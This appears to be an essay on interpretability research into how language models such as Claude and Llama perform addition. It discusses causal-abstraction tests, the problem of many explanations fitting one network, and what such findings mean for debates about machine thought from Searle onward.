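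In the schoolbook method, by contrast, a child adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. The tens digit depends on the carry, so a child who lost track of the units column would not know whether it should be 8 or 9.

Anthropic's researchers intervened on the model in a similar way. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path shut down but the estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. Both wrong answers keep the 9 in the tens place, as expected if that digit came from the estimate and not from a carry. The last digits are harder to explain. The 8 might come from adding 9 to itself, but then adding 6 to itself should have made the second answer 92.

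The researchers also asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The features behind its answer in this conversation were the same as before, so it had not switched to the schoolbook method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately. An interrogator who asked the same question in a Turing Test would have received the explanation a human would give, although the model had done the calculation another way. Nisbett and Wilson found that people's reports can also miss the real causes of their answers, so the model's false explanation is not evidence that it was not thinking.

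There is evidence that a model's explanations are a poor guide to its methods. The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, point out that a person who can explain a task can usually do it too, and normally follows the principles she explains. In a model, separate mechanisms may support explaining a task and doing it. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, then paired "out" with "soft" when completing a poem, and then correctly said that the two words do not rhyme.

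Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 plus 9" feature Claude used for 36 + 59 was also active when nobody had asked for a sum, which suggests that Claude had not simply memorised the answer. The model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and had to predict the year. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The model had evidently memorised the sums of single digits, as many people do, and could use them in unfamiliar settings.

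The study's graphs describe the imitation network, which reproduces the original imperfectly, so they provide only hypotheses about the original until someone tests them. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes.

### Do other models add in the same way?

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that, in a range of models, separate groups of neurons produce the different digits of an answer, and presents this as evidence that models do not rely on rough heuristics alone. Treating each column separately sounds more like the schoolbook method, except that in that method each column also depends on the carry from the one before. If the groups work independently, they must get the carry in some other way.

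*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) examines whether a Llama model adds digit by digit with carries, as people do. It cites earlier results suggesting that models were matching familiar patterns. Those models were good at ordinary sums but did badly with unfamiliar symbols, and some failed to treat A + B and B + A as the same sum.

Queloz and Beckmann describe a more surprising result, which Feucht and colleagues published in 2026. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same group of 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes eight months after June, it turns the question into 8 + 6. It represents the total, 14, as a position on each of several circles. On a circle with five positions, 14 falls in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but on a circle with twenty positions, all four fall in different places. Later layers convert 14 into the second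 month, February. The researchers had expected the model to use a circle with twelve positions, which would have returned to January after December.

Whether Claude and Llama add in the same way depends on how detailed the description is. Broadly, both models combine several partial facts about the sum until only one answer fits. One such fact is the last digit, which is the number's position on a circle of ten. In more detail, Llama's circles look quite unlike Claude's estimate of "near 92", though neither description includes carrying the 1.

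### What would prove that a machine runs a procedure?

Researchers can sometimes read a concept from a network's internal state even if the network doesn't compute it. While a model is adding 36 and 59, for example, a researcher might be able to work out from its state whether the sum involves a carry, simply because the state contains both numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists it as a common error to conclude from such a reading that the network computes the concept.

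Changing the state is a better test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The puzzle shows two pairs of pictures and asks whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. One obvious procedure has three steps:

1. Decide whether the first two pictures match.
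2. Decide whether the second two match.
3. Answer "yes" if the first two decisions agree, and "no" if they differ.

Suppose a network sees two squares, then a smiling face and a frowning one. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no". To test whether the network follows this procedure, researchers look for an internal state that might record whether the second pair matches. They show the network two smiling faces, copy that state, and use it to replace the corresponding state in the original run. The pictures in the original run have not changed, but the procedure now predicts "yes". If the network's answers agree with the procedure's predictions after every such swap, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network.

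In symbols, the condition is:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the procedure, and i is a change to the network. The function ω maps i to the corresponding change to the procedure, and τ translates the network's states into the procedure's. So changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as making the corresponding change to the procedure and running that.

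Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the puzzle does implement the three-step procedure. The network had spread each decision over many neurons and stored several things in the same ones, so researchers found the decisions only by looking at combinations of neurons.

The same test could show that a model carries the 1. In the schoolbook method, the carry is 1 for 36 + 59 and 0 for 31 + 52. If researchers found a state that seemed to hold the carry and copied it from the second sum into the first, a model using this method should answer 85 instead of 95. A model that did this, and also matched the method in many other swaps, would be strongly equivalent to the schoolbook method at that level of description.

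### When too many explanations fit

However, a network can pass such tests for several procedures at once. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The two methods always give the same answer but produce different intermediate results.

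The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could search it thoroughly. They first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, and found 85. Each part had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps, or 45,543 in all. Then they started with a procedure and looked for neurons that passed the swapping test. They tried only two procedures and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another.

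Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations found by the first method from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues admit that these are toy networks and that language models might not have the same problem, but they think anyone who believes language models avoid it should explain why.

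Evidence about a model's circuits may depend on the analyst's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and concludes that such evidence does not hold up when those choices change. It also mentions two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both partly correct.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. The swapping test depends on a mapping between the network's states and the steps of the procedure. If there is no limit on how complicated that mapping can be, then under fairly weak assumptions any network that solves a task implements any procedure for solving it. This is because a network's internal state usually preserves all the information in its input, so the mapping itself can compute what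 the procedure would have computed.

Their experiments went further than the proof. They used untrained language models that could not do the task, which was to work out from a short story who had received something. With a complicated enough mapping, these models perfectly matched a sensible procedure for the task.

Geiger and colleagues recognise this as a stronger version of Searle's argument about the wall that runs WordStar. Chalmers and Block's reply to Searle is no longer enough, because the mappings in the new result still hold when the inputs change, and even when the network's internal states are changed. To claim that a network runs one procedure and not another, one must also limit which mappings count.

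One obvious limit is to allow only simple mappings. Most researchers use linear mappings, which do little more than add up neurons with different weights. Sutter and colleagues found that linear mappings matched the procedure well only once the model had been trained to do the task. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear mappings can pick out a "parasite", an unrelated feature that mimics the one researchers are looking for. In one test, a mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

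Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge an explanation by whether it predicts what the network will do in new situations. If a child solves the picture puzzle by the three-step procedure, she should also solve it with arrows pointing up or down. An explanation that fits only the examples used to find it will probably fail in new situations. Sutter and colleagues agree that their proof does not guarantee success on unseen inputs, and they call its mappings an extreme form of overfitting. But they scored their experimental mappings on examples held back from training, so the new situations would have to differ in kind from the training examples.

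This reply works well for a task as open-ended as conversation, but it helps less with the tiny network, because "exclusive or" has only four input combinations and every surviving explanation already fits all of them.

Queloz and Beckmann also reply that some of the variety is really in the network. In an experiment they describe, Chen and colleagues searched the language model GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task alone, discouraging each search from reusing connections found earlier. They found several sets with little overlap. If a model has several mechanisms for the same task, there may be no single answer to how it does the task, and one mechanism might resemble a human one while the others do not.

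The addition study is still evidence against the schoolbook method, because the tens digit stayed correct when suppressing features made the units path fail. That evidence holds even if "near 92 and ending in 5" is not the only correct description of what the model did instead.

### What is the machine being compared with?

To show that a machine adds as people do, researchers would also have to know how people add. Geiger and colleagues imagine psychologists who could record all the activity in a brain and alter it as precisely as they liked. Nobody is close to doing this with a brain, but researchers can do it with a neural network, limited only by their computing power.

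Children learn the schoolbook method, and many adults would describe it, but adults may not use it for sums in their heads. Someone might add 60 to 36 and take away 1. Someone else might estimate the total and then work out the last digit, much as Claude seems to. People may also differ in how they add, as Townsend and Fific found they do in how they search their memories. The evidence that Claude does not carry the 1 therefore suggests that it differs from the textbook method, but we still don't know whether it differs from a particular person.

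*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two models share a procedure without first specifying the procedure. This could avoid some of the arguments about how to describe each model's procedure. But the test compares the models' internal states, so comparing a model with a person this way would require the kind of access to brains that Geiger and colleagues could only imagine.

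### From the process to thought

To tell whether a model thinks, we would need a theory of which processes count as thought, even if we had a complete account of how the model converses.

Queloz and Beckmann propose a theory of this kind for understanding. They hold that a model understands what it is doing when it has "sound circuitry", it applies this circuitry correctly to the case at hand, and the circuitry controls its answer. Sound circuitry means internal mechanisms that reflect the structure of the subject and would reliably give correct answers.

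On this theory, looking inside can count for or against a model. In one study, GPT-2 learned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones without understanding them. It relied on the actors' names, and replacing a name often reversed its classification. Another model learned to predict taxi routes through Manhattan, but it sometimes made impossible moves, especially when researchers forced it to take detours. The researchers concluded that it had not learned the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map inside the model and traced its mistakes to a weakness in keeping track of where the taxi was, so it understood more than those mistakes suggested.

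The theory also allows a machine to understand addition without adding as people do. Queloz and Beckmann warn against ruling out a rough estimate as part of understanding, because Claude's estimate and its separate path for finding the last digit are reliable together, though neither would be enough alone.

A pocket calculator also has sound circuitry for addition, but few people think it understands numbers. Queloz and Beckmann are adapting the concept of understanding to help doctors, judges and others decide when to trust a model's answers. That aim is sensible, but people can trust a calculator completely without believing that it thinks.

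Functionalists can make more use of the internal evidence, because it concerns causal relations that a conversation doesn't reveal. Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. A state that records whether two faces match can meet all three. However, they assume for simplicity that the system's inputs and outputs already have meanings, and Searle denies this about the symbols in the Chinese Room.

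No finding of this sort would persuade Searle that a machine thinks. He holds that no program is sufficient for a mind, and his water pipes could in principle have the same graph of features. Studying a machine's procedures could not show him that its hardware had the brain's power to cause thought. If researchers found a model that carried the 1 exactly as a schoolchild does, he could accept that it followed the child's method and still call it a simulation of her thinking.
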